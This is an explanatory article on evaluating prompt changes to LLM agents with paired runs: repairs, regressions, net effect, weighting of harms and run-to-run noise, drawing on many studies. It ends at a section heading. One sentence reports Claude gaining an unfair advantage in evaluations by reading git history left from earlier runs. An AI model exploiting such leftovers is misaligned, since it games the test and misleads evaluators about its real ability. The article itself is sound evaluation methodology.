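# Measuring the net effect of a prompt change on an LLM agent with paired runs

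## Agents, prompt changes and paired runs

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps. It calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call, until it finishes or runs out of budget. Developers often adjust an agent by changing the text it reads, for example by adding a line to its instructions, putting a file of project notes in the repository, or having the surrounding software insert a reminder halfway through a task. These edits are very easy to make, but their effects are hard to judge. A new instruction can lead the agent to solve some tasks it used to fail and fail others it used to solve. The agent may also pass a task once and fail it the next time without any edit. Evaluators therefore run the agent on the same tasks with and without the change and compare the results task by task to estimate whether the change helped, by how much, and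 how certain that estimate is.

### Tasks, graders and runs

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools and context and carries out the actions the model requests. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) uses "harness" for the software at work during a session and "scaffolding" for the assembly of the agent beforehand, while Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two terms as synonyms. The guide also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. This limits what any single experiment can show, because a prompt change that helps one model in one harness may do nothing for another combination.

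*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) defines a task instance for coding agents as an issue I, which describes a bug to fix or a feature to add; the repository R before the fix; a test suite T; and a reference patch X that solves the issue. The agent receives I and R and produces its own patch. It succeeds if every test in T passes on R with that patch applied. When the researchers wrote new tests for their benchmark, CTXBench, they used X to check them, verifying that the tests failed on R and passed once X was applied.

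The test suite here is an automatic grader, code that turns the result of an attempt into a score, most simply pass or fail. It should check the state of the world at the end of the attempt. Anthropic points out that when a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is still whether a reservation exists in the database. Graders can also have bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, in part because the grader rejected 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991…. Its score rose to 95% with the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness.

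A grader bug that affects both sides of a comparison is harmless only if the prompt change doesn't alter how often the agent encounters it. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) used spreadsheet tasks whose grader could not compute several modern Excel functions and failed correct answers that contained them. With such a grader, an instruction that moved the agent from typing values to writing formulas would look harmful even if every formula were right.

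A run is one attempt at one task, from a fresh start to a grade. Anthropic calls this a "trial". The pass rate is the share of runs that pass. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between using such a figure to measure how well a system does on a fixed benchmark and using it to estimate how well the system would do across the larger population of similar questions. Both uses average over tasks that differ a great deal. Each task has its own pass probability, which is the chance that one run passes it. In Anthropic's example, this is 90% for one task and 50% for another.

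### Four kinds of change to the text

A prompt-level intervention changes only the text that the agent reads, and leaves the model's weights, the tools and the tasks as they were. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, only one of which fits this definition. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium, which doesn't count because it changed a setting. In April, it added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that opens every session, which is the simplest form of prompt-level intervention.

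The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no loss in the evaluations it ran. While investigating user complaints, engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In combination with other prompt edits, the instruction had made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after shipping it. The post does not give the number of tasks and runs behind the 3% figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop could be due to chance.

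A context file is a document in the repository that the harness loads at the start of a session. AGENTS.md is a shared format for such files, used by more than 60,000 open-source projects. Its website describes it as a README for agents, a place for build steps, test commands and conventions that would clutter the README that people read. The format has no required fields, and a large repository can have a separate file in each package (OpenAI's main repository had 88 at one count), so the size of the intervention varies widely. The developers' files in CTXBench range from 24 to 2,003 words, with a mean of 641. Gloaguen and colleagues ran their agents with no context file, with a file that the agent had generated through its own recommended command, and, where the repository had one, with the developers' file.

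A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, such as editing PDF documents, and an agent loads it in stages. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent starts with the name and a short description of every installed skill in its system prompt. The body of a skill enters the context only when the model judges it relevant and opens the file. Longer skills point to further files. The PDF skill, for example, keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate document. Installing a skill therefore changes the prompt for every task, including those on which the agent never opens the body, so any evaluation has to count those tasks too. Some skills also include scripts for the agent to run. These add a tool as well as text, so comparing runs with and without such a skill measures their combined effect.

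The last kind is a reminder, a short message that the harness inserts during a run. Bui gives the example of a coding agent whose system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit. The agent complies for the first few turns but stops after about 20 tool calls, as file contents and command output accumulate in the conversation, although the rule is still in its context. In OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui describes, eight detectors examine the conversation before each new call to the model. One fires after five or more file reads in a row, and another fires when the agent tries to finish with items left on its to-do list. The harness then appends a matching message in the user's role. A counter limits repeats, and the limit for unfinished to-do items is two. Claude Code has a simpler version, which a user can configure to put project conventions back into the context each time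 the harness has summarised an overlong conversation, according to Anthropic's guide to hooks.

Reminders are awkward to study because their text depends on what the agent has done so far. A system-prompt instruction is the same in every run that includes it, but two runs of the same task under the same reminder system may receive different reminders, or one run may receive none.

### What pairing holds fixed

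In a paired comparison, the agent runs every task twice, once without the change (the baseline arm) and once with it (the intervention arm). Both runs start from the same environment and use the same model, harness, settings and grader, so only the text differs. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test reminders, running a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, twice on each of 200 coding tasks. The first run had no reminders. In the second, the agent restarted the task from the beginning, and a reminder mechanism checked each tool result and, depending on the result, inserted a message before the next action. Luo and colleagues compared counts of errors along the way, but the same design also works for comparing passes and failures. Tank and Nama applied it to skills on a larger scale, with 486 office tasks, three combinations of model and harness, and four conditions (no skills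 and three different skill libraries), for a total of 5,832 runs.

Files in the workspace can bias a paired comparison. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic observed that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history from previous runs. If an evaluator ran the baseline arm first and the intervention arm second in the same workspace, the effect of such leftovers would look like a benefit of the new prompt. The baseline arm can also receive the treatment by accident. An agent that gets no context file from the harness may still find AGENTS.md while browsing the repository, so Gloaguen and colleagues removed the developers' files for the runs without one. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), which compares several ways to feed such files to an agent, deletes the workspace copy in every condition, so that the injected text is the only context of this kind the agent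 gets.

Pairing is worth this trouble because tasks differ so much in difficulty. Suppose first that an evaluator draws 20 tasks for the baseline arm and another 20 for the intervention arm from a large pool. Half the tasks in the pool are easy, with a pass probability of 90%, and half are hard, with 30%. A new instruction adds 5 percentage points to both. For simplicity, the example ignores run-to-run chance, so each arm scores exactly what its pass probabilities imply. By chance, the baseline arm gets 12 easy tasks and 8 hard ones, while the intervention arm gets 8 easy and 12 hard.

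| Arm | Tasks | Expected passes out of 20 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 easy, 8 hard | 13.2 | 66% |
| Intervention, separate tasks | 8 easy, 12 hard | 11.8 | 59% |
| Intervention, same tasks as baseline | 12 easy, 8 hard | 14.2 | 71% |

A helpful instruction appears to lower performance by 7 points when the two arms run separate tasks, but the measured effect is its true gain of 5 points when both arms run the same tasks. A less lopsided draw would also be misleading. Each extra easy task in the baseline arm shifts the comparison by 3 points against the instruction, so a surplus of two is enough to make it look harmful, and a surplus of two or more occurs in about 32% of draws.

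Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. Write N for the number of tasks, and p and q for a task's pass probabilities in the baseline and intervention arms. The variance of the difference between the two pass rates is then

- unpaired: (variance of baseline scores + variance of intervention scores) / N
- paired: the unpaired variance − 2 × Cov(p, q) / N

The covariance Cov(p, q) is large when the tasks that are hard in one arm are also hard in the other. In Miller's example, with continuous scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between two models, pairing removes a third of the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that similar models tend to do similarly on each question, which makes the reduction possible. An agent with one extra instruction shares its model, tools and harness with the agent it is compared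 to, so nearly the same tasks should be hard for both.

With run-to-run randomness included, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference for the pool of easy and hard tasks above from about 15 percentage points to about 12, without requiring more runs. That is still far too large to reliably detect the true effect of 5 points. The remaining error comes entirely from the randomness of single runs, which pairing does not remove.

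### Where the idea comes from

Matched pairs are standard in experimental statistics, and Miller drew on that literature in recommending that evaluators analyse the difference on each question instead of two overall scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* likens a fixed set of questions to subjects on whom anyone can repeat an experiment.

Researchers have used the same method of counting when replacing one model with another. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers and used "negative flip" for an image that the old model labels correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. In their example, two networks that were identical except for their random starting weights both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the images. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses negative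 flips in classifiers that have to learn new classes over time.

Studies of self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and then answers again, have produced similar counts. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of self-correction. *MatSciBench* (2025) counted 342 answers that self-correction made worse and 233 that it improved, across five models answering materials science questions. In these studies the model revises an existing answer, so every change follows from the review. But two paired agent runs each start the task from scratch, so when they end differently, the prompt change may or may not be the reason.

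## Repairs, regressions and the net effect

An agent can pass a task in both the baseline and intervention runs, fail it in both, or pass it in only one. A repair is a task that the agent failed in the baseline run and passed in the intervention run, and a regression is the reverse. The table sorts 94 document questions that Tank and Nama gave to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first without skills and then with a skill library.

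| | Passed with skills | Failed with skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed without skills** | 66 retained successes (a) | 2 regressions (b) | 68 |
| **Failed without skills** | 10 repairs (c) | 16 residual failures (d) | 26 |
| **Total** | 76 | 18 | 94 |

The agent passed a + b tasks in the baseline arm and a + c in the intervention arm. The retained successes are in both totals, so they cancel when one pass rate is subtracted from the other:

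(a + c)/N − (a + b)/N = (c − b)/N

Here that is (10 − 2)/94, or 8.5 percentage points. The pass-rate difference and the net effect are the same number.

The totals do not determine the number of repairs and regressions. If the agent passed 68 tasks without skills and 76 with them, the net effect is 8 tasks, but that could come from 8 repairs and no regressions, 26 repairs and 18 regressions, or anything in between. To tell which, an evaluator has to keep the result of every task in both arms.

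### The Regression Tax study

The study produced 18 such tables, one for each combination of skill library, agent and benchmark. The agents were MiniMax-M2.7 in the OpenCode harness, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The 94 document questions come from OfficeQA-Pro, where the agent has to find figures in long US Treasury reports and calculate with them. The other 392 tasks come from SpreadsheetBench, a collection of real requests from Excel forums. In these, the agent has to edit a workbook.

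To make the libraries, Tank and Nama first ran each agent without skills and listed the recurring causes of failure in the records. Three skill-writing tools then worked from this list. Anthropic's tool tests each draft with and without the skill and keeps it only if a measured run improved. OpenAI's tool writes each skill in one pass and checks only the structure of the files. The third tool, which Tank and Nama built, has the model criticise and rewrite its own draft. The agents then ran the benchmarks again with each library. Because the skills were based on failures on these same benchmarks, the repair counts may be higher than they would be on new tasks.

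Over the 18 comparisons, Tank and Nama counted 553 repairs and 324 regressions. Regressions cancelled 59% of the repairs, leaving a net effect of 229, or about 5 points in the average pass rate. Some tasks are counted more than once, because the three libraries for each agent share one no-skill run. About one pair in five changed outcome. Every comparison had regressions, from 2 to 41. OpenAI's library with MiniMax on the spreadsheets had the most, with 41 regressions and 45 repairs, so 86 tasks changed outcome while the pass rate rose by one point.

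Counting only repairs can put the libraries in the wrong order. With Sonnet on OfficeQA-Pro, the three libraries repaired 10, 11 and 12 tasks but regressed 2, 4 and 7. Their net effects were therefore +8, +7 and +5, the reverse of their order by repairs. Tank and Nama generalise from this pattern in their abstract, stating that the best libraries win mainly by regressing less. Their table only partly supports that. With MiniMax on the spreadsheets, Anthropic's library beat OpenAI's by a net 23 tasks, 17 of which came from extra repairs.

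Two libraries can also have the same net effect while changing the outcomes of different numbers of tasks. On OfficeQA-Pro with GPT-5.4-mini, one library had 17 repairs and 15 regressions, and another had 11 repairs and 9 regressions. Both had a net effect of +2, but the first changed 32 outcomes and the second changed 20.

### Proposed causes of regression

One of the two authors compared the records of both runs for each of the 81 regressions on OfficeQA-Pro and assigned it a cause. The categories are grounding (finding and reading the right inputs), the method applied to those inputs, and verification of the result.

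The largest group, with 59 cases, is grounding displacement, in which a skill's procedure leads the agent to the wrong table, year or definition on a task whose inputs it had previously read correctly. One question asked how much US public-works spending differed between 1934 and 1946, in millions of dollars. Without skills, the MiniMax agent read 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With Anthropic's library, it opened a skill about navigating the documents, read 949 for 1934, and subtracted correctly to get 542.

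In another 14 cases, the agent never opens a skill, but the skill descriptions in its prompt change what it does. Tank and Nama call this skill-description osmosis. In one case, Sonnet had to calculate a moving average of a customs-duty rate, and the correct answer was 37.7%. It answered 37.708% without skills and 38.757% with each of the three libraries, though it never opened a skill. Getting the same wrong answer three times is unlikely to be chance. The words "revised" and "customs" appear in some of the descriptions and may have steered it towards a revised series.

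In verification displacement, following the skill's procedure leads the agent to skip a check it would otherwise have made on its answer. The evidence for this cause is thin, since there are only three cases and all of them also involve a grounding error. In one, MiniMax had to report the average growth of spending by the judicial branch, along with the slope and intercept of a fitted trend. It got all three right without skills. With two skills from Anthropic's library open, it used a different growth figure and never reached a checked final answer. The remaining five regressions fit none of the three causes.

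A regression counted as osmosis only if it showed some sign of influence, such as the same change under several libraries or an echo of a description's wording. The standard for grounding displacement was looser, since the agent only had to open a skill and then misread an input. GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill file on at least 99% of the OfficeQA-Pro questions, so almost any misreading in its second run would qualify, even one the skill did not cause. Grounding displacement accounts for 34 of its 37 regressions. The count of 59 is therefore good evidence that answers went wrong at the reading stage, but weaker evidence that skills were the cause. SpreadsheetBench allowed only a coarser scheme, under which 95 of the 243 regressions had no identified cause and another 32 were grader errors.

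*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) offers a partial check from two other benchmarks. It compares runs that used a skill with reference runs that solved the same task, and attributes 125 failures to skills. Obviously irrelevant skills rarely caused these failures. More often, a skill looked relevant but led the agent to implement a required element wrongly or omit it, much as the navigation skill did in the public-works question. The paper also identifies 182 cases where a skill made the agent less efficient, and notes that agents often treat a skill's checklist as mandatory. This complicates Tank and Nama's advice to put more checks into skills, because extra checks also add work for the agent.

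### Guides for web tasks

The same turnover appears with a simpler intervention. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks in a simulated shop, a forum, GitLab and other sites. In both arms the agent kept a structured memory of its progress. In the intervention arm it also received, for most tasks, a short guide with useful navigation routes, fields to fill in and points to check, but not the answer.

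With a limit of 25 actions, the agent solved 57 tasks without guides and 63 with them. These counts include successes that the automatic grader missed but human reviewers credited. There were 20 repairs and 14 regressions, so 34 tasks, about a fifth of the set, changed outcome for a net gain of six. With a limit of 15 actions, there were 8 repairs and 5 regressions.

The 14 regressions are 8% of all tasks but 25% of the 57 tasks that the agent had solved without guides, which are the only ones it could lose. Research on model updates often uses this second denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), for example, defines the "negative flip rate" as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. When the baseline pass rate is low, the same regressions look much more serious with this denominator than as a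 share of all tasks.

Individual tasks suggest how a guide can help or hurt the agent. One guide gave a direct route to the shop's bestseller report and the right date range, and the agent solved a task it had failed. On a task that asked for the February sales report, the agent with a guide set the dates but stopped before running the report. An incomplete guide to finding the café nearest to a library led the agent to choose a café that the map did not support. Over the 20 repaired tasks, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, which fits the idea that a good guide saves the agent a lot of searching. Gan and colleagues point out that a poor guide can lead the agent to a wrong result just as efficiently.

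### Whether the net effect is enough

A developer could object that this detail is irrelevant to the decision. The aim is to solve as many tasks as possible, the pass-rate difference already shows which prompt does that, and Tank and Nama themselves stress that the two numbers are identical. Dawid and Senn (2023) make the same argument about medicine in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. The treatment might harm nobody, or it might prevent recovery in as many as 21% of patients, and we can't tell which from the recovery rates. Dawid and Senn say this doesn't matter, because treating everyone gives the most recoveries, so any rule that recommends otherwise out of concern for the harmed group must leave more people ill.

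The argument is correct if every success is worth the same, regardless of what would have happened otherwise, and if the only choice is to treat everyone or no one. Both conditions often fail for prompt changes.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, show what happens without the first condition. They use the same four-way table, with separate values for a useful treatment and a harmful one. In the notation used here, if a repair is worth V and a regression costs L, then the value of a change, ignoring what it costs to run, is

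V × c − L × b = V × (c − b) − (L − V) × b

When L equals V, the last term disappears and only the net effect matters. When L is larger than V, each regression adds an extra penalty, and the change is worthwhile only if the ratio of repairs to regressions, c/b, exceeds L/V.

Suppose a company uses the Sonnet agent for document questions like those in OfficeQA-Pro. Each repair saves an employee 20 minutes of looking up the figure by hand. Each regression adds 40 minutes of work, because someone has to trace a wrong figure in a finished report and then look up the correct one. With the study's counts, the three libraries have the following net effects.

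| Library written by | Repairs | Regressions | Net effect | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tool | 10 | 2 | +8 | 200 − 80 = 120 |
| Tank and Nama's tool | 11 | 4 | +7 | 220 − 160 = 60 |
| OpenAI's tool | 12 | 7 | +5 | 240 − 280 = −40 |

The agent solves five more tasks with OpenAI's library than without skills, but the library takes up the company's time. The web guides would fail the same test, since their ratio of repairs to regressions is only 1.4 (20 to 14).

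A regression is likely to do more harm when people have learned which tasks they can hand over. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a simple classifier. Online workers labeled objects as defective or not, either by accepting an AI's recommendation or by working out the answer themselves. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and doing the work themselves earned nothing. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update added no new kinds of error. If it did, they ended up worse off than workers whose AI had never improved, because a new error where a worker trusts the AI turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16, whereas a new success earns nothing until the worker notices it and starts accepting those answers.

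Benchmark tasks may not include the work that users of a coding agent depend on. Anthropic's first evaluations missed the harm done by a length limit in Claude Code's prompt. Anthropic then committed to running a broad suite of evaluations for each model on every change to that prompt, and to gradually rolling out any change that might make the agent less capable.

### Where to apply the weights

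Weighting regressions more heavily than repairs can lead to the wrong choice when outcomes are partly random. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a player who can switch from a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. Switching is clearly better. But if the two outcomes are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that the new gun spares a player whom the old one would have killed, and a 5/42 chance of the reverse. Under a rule that counts a death caused twice as much as a life saved, the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

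The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose a new instruction raises the pass probability of every task from 50% to 60%. With one independent run per arm, on average 30% of tasks will be repairs (0.5 × 0.6) and 20% will be regressions (0.5 × 0.4). If regressions count double, the score is 30 − 40 = −10, and the developer rejects an instruction that made every task more likely to pass. An instruction with no effect would score 25 − 50 = −25. Gelman and Mikhaeil propose applying the weights to the change in each unit's probability, which for an agent is the per-task effect. No task's pass probability falls in this example, so the double weight would not apply.

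That repair is still disputed. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove that a decision-maker can weigh harms more heavily than benefits without contradiction, as long as the preferences cover what would have happened under each option. They also argue that weighting probabilities creates its own ambiguities. Their counterexample to the roulette story uses the same probabilities for a judge choosing between release and cash bail. The judge might reasonably care more about the people whom bail pushes into reoffending than about the slightly larger number whom it keeps from reoffending.

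For a prompt change, Gelman and Mikhaeil's version seems the better fit. A user who brings a task to the agent next week will get a fresh run, so any harm from the change is a reduction in that user's probability of success. Unlike doctors, evaluators can run the same task many times in both arms and estimate the two probabilities. The minutes in the table above are a valid forecast only if the seven regressions of OpenAI's library are tasks that the agent would now usually fail.

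### Keeping the repairs and avoiding the regressions

Dawid and Senn's argument also assumes that the developer doesn't know which cases are likely to benefit. If the developer did, they too would treat only the cases with a positive expected effect. A prompt change is easy to apply selectively, and the split between repairs and regressions shows how much selective use could gain. If Gan and colleagues had known which 14 tasks would regress, they could have withheld the guides for those tasks and solved 77 tasks instead of 63. This is an upper limit, because no selection rule can predict the changes that are due to chance.

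Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, built a system that makes this selection. They ran an agent 12 times on each of 15 development tasks, with a random subset of its skills switched on each time. They estimated a skill's effect on a task as the pass rate of the runs with the skill minus the pass rate of the runs without it. For each new task, the system finds the most similar development tasks and hides the skills that seemed to lower the pass rate on them. One skill has the agent check the response to each call in a series of calls that change data. Its average effect was +0.05, but the estimates ranged from +0.71 on tasks with many such changes to −0.23 on tasks that only read data.

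On 417 hard tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps, GPT-5.1 solved 52.5% without skills, 49.9% with a full skill library, and 66.4% with the complete system. The complete system hides some skills, but it also rewrites the library and adds five handwritten templates, so hiding skills accounts for only part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time on an easier set, hiding skills contributed 7.5 of the 15.5 points gained. They also report that more than 90% of the skills help on some tasks and hurt on others, but each estimate rests on about five runs with the skill and seven without, so chance alone could produce much of the spread. Better evidence is that performance fell by 4.7 points when they hid the skills with the best scores instead of the worst.

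The split can also guide which edits to accept. In *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes skills for itself and tests each proposed edit on up to 36 tasks, half of which it had previously failed and half passed. It keeps an edit only if the edit improves the net effect and no more of the previously passed tasks fail than in a fresh run with the current skills.

Moll and colleagues then removed the second condition, so that the agent accepted any edit with a positive net effect. This comes close to a direct test of the developer's objection. On a benchmark of clinical record-keeping tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120b reached 88.8% with both conditions, 81.8% with the net effect alone, and 80.2% when the agent counted only repairs. The limit on regressions seems to have helped, perhaps because damage from successive edits accumulates. If only the net effect mattered,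 the limit should have lowered the score, because it rules out edits that would have raised the total. However, these are averages over three training runs, and the results varied by several points between runs.

The skill and web-guide studies ran each task only once per arm, so some of their repairs and regressions would have appeared without any change to the prompt. In the web study's comparison with 15 actions, 22 tasks had no guide, yet one of them went from failure to success and another from success to failure.

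## How often outcomes change when nothing has been changed

Two runs of the same task can differ by chance rather than because of the prompt. A paired comparison counts these chance flips as repairs or regressions, just as it counts real effects. The expected number of chance flips depends on the tasks' pass probabilities.

### Expected repairs and regressions

Let p_i and q_i be the pass probabilities of task i in the baseline and intervention arms. Assume that the two runs are independent, so that luck in one has no bearing on the other. The pair is then a repair with probability (1 − p_i)q_i, because the baseline run has to fail and the intervention run has to pass. It is a regression with probability p_i(1 − q_i). Adding up over all tasks gives the expected counts:

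- repairs: Σ(1 − p_i)q_i
- regressions: Σp_i(1 − q_i)
- net effect: Σ(1 − p_i)q_i − Σp_i(1 − q_i) = Σ(q_i − p_i)

The product p_i × q_i cancels in the last line, so the expected net effect is the sum of the per-task effects. Chance adds to the counts of both repairs and regressions but doesn't bias their difference. If the prompt change does nothing, q_i equals p_i, and the expected numbers of repairs and regressions are each Σp_i(1 − p_i). Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to this sum. A task with a pass probability of 50% adds the most, 0.25.

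In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, an agent always passes 40, never passes 30, and passes each of the other 30 with probability 0.5. A developer compares the current prompt first with itself and then with a version that includes a new instruction, which raises that probability to 0.6 and harms no task.

| Comparison | Expected repairs | Expected regressions | Expected net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
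| Same prompt in both arms | 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 | 0 |
| With the new instruction | 30 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9 | 30 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6 | +3 |

On average, 15 tasks change outcome with or without the new instruction. With it, six of these changes are regressions, even though the instruction makes no task harder. Subtracting the 7.5 repairs expected by chance from the 9 observed gives 1.5, half the true gain of 3, because the instruction also prevents 1.5 of the regressions expected by chance.

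Single comparisons vary widely around these averages. The net effect is +3 or better in about 26% of comparisons with the same prompt in both arms, and it is zero or negative about as often with the helpful instruction. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) contains a real case with the same counts. Its baseline agent ran twice on 100 tasks with identical prompts and passed 88 tasks the first time and 91 the second, with nine repairs and six regressions.

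The expected number of flips depends on how pass probability varies across tasks, as well as on the overall pass rate. The 100 tasks above have an average pass probability of 55%. If the agent always passed 55 tasks and never passed the other 45, two identical arms would get the same result on every task. If each task had a pass probability of 55%, the two arms would produce about 25 repairs and 25 regressions.

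Real task sets fall between these extremes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. The reported run-to-run variation implies about 7 repairs and 7 regressions between two single runs. There would be about 20 of each if all the tasks were equally hard.

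The number of tasks with mixed results also depends on the model. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 database tasks in all three runs, failed 28 in all three, and had mixed results on 7. DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o each had mixed results on 21 or 22. Three matching results don't prove that a model will always pass or always fail a task, since a model with a 90% chance of passing will pass three times in a row 73% of the time.

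### Measured run-to-run noise

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and tested each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst scores from ten identical passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who tested an agent once before an edit and once after it could therefore see a gain of several points even if the edit had no effect.

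The median standard deviation of a run's score was 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks. If runs are independent, the variance of the number of passes is Σp_i(1 − p_i), which is 7.5², or about 56. Two runs of the same unchanged agent would then differ by about 56 repairs and 56 regressions, more than a fifth of the benchmark. The study's other figures are consistent with this. One agent, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on about 37%.

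The total number of passes can stay almost the same even when many tasks change outcome. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) tested an agent that controls a simulated robot arm, running it three times on 51 tasks. It passed 30, 30 and 31 tasks, but 20 tasks changed outcome between runs. Each of those 20 tasks differs in two of the three possible pairs of runs, so two runs differ on about 13 tasks on average, or 26%.

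The noise was high partly because Yang and Xu needed tasks that the agent could get better at. The tasks that a prompt change is most likely to affect are often the ones where chance matters most. With unlimited model calls, the agent solved 47 of the 51 tasks, which left almost no room for improvement, so they limited it to 14 calls per task. At that limit, it passed about half of the multi-step tasks.

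*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu et al., 2026) found the same thing with web agents. Wei and colleagues gave an agent 224 tasks on a classified-ads site and varied how it saw the page, for example as text or as a screenshot. Rerunning three of these versions changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks. Of the 88 contested tasks, which some versions had solved and others had not, 51% changed outcome on a rerun, compared with 3% of the other 136. This difference is inflated because the rerun versions also helped decide which tasks counted as contested. When Wei and colleagues defined the contested tasks using only the other versions, the ratio between the two rates fell from about 17 to about 4.

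Two more benchmarks included identical reruns. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents operate individual parts of a user interface, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has them handle customer requests in business software.

| Source | Tasks | Change in pass rate between identical runs | Tasks whose outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Xu | 51 | 0 to 2 points | 26% |
| *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini using screenshots | 278 | 0 points | 17.3% |
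| *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* | 100 | 3 points | 15% |
| Wei and colleagues | 224 | 0.9 to 2.2 points | 12.1% to 14.3% |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash, last two rounds | 555 | 0 points | 5.4% |

In Tank and Nama's skill study, about one pair in five changed outcome, which is within the range in this table. Chance could therefore account for many of the regressions they tried to explain, although the comparison is loose because their agents and tasks were different.

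Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the rates are measured over the same number of runs. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) reports that 11.8% to 20.4% of 361 desktop tasks had mixed results over three runs. The equivalent figure for two runs is two-thirds of that, about 8% to 14%.

Totals stay stable because flips in opposite directions cancel. If two identical runs differ on F tasks, each flip is equally likely to be a repair or a regression, so the net effect has a standard deviation of √F, which grows much more slowly than F. With 1,000 tasks, the running example would have about 150 flips but a standard deviation of only about 12 tasks, or 1.2 points.

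Two totals can also match by luck. For the robot agent, √13 is 3.6 tasks, so its three totals were closer together than one would normally expect. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of its last two rounds on *CRM-Agent-Bench*, after passing only 464 in the first.

Identical runs also vary when they are graded on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the pairings' averages.

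### Why identical runs diverge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and usually draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how such a draw affects an agent. Each action and its result become part of what the model reads next, so a different token can lead to a different search, file and plan.

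Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task token by token. For DeepSWE-preview in a minimal harness, the median first difference came at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through the run. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on a task to make a class in the Django web framework iterable had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to one file without checking that it was the right one, inserted the new method in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

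Most early differences must be harmless, though. Runs usually diverge within the first 1% of their length, but by the estimate above nearly four in five tasks still end the same way. A difference matters when it leads the agent down a path it doesn't recover from. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier for this reason, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

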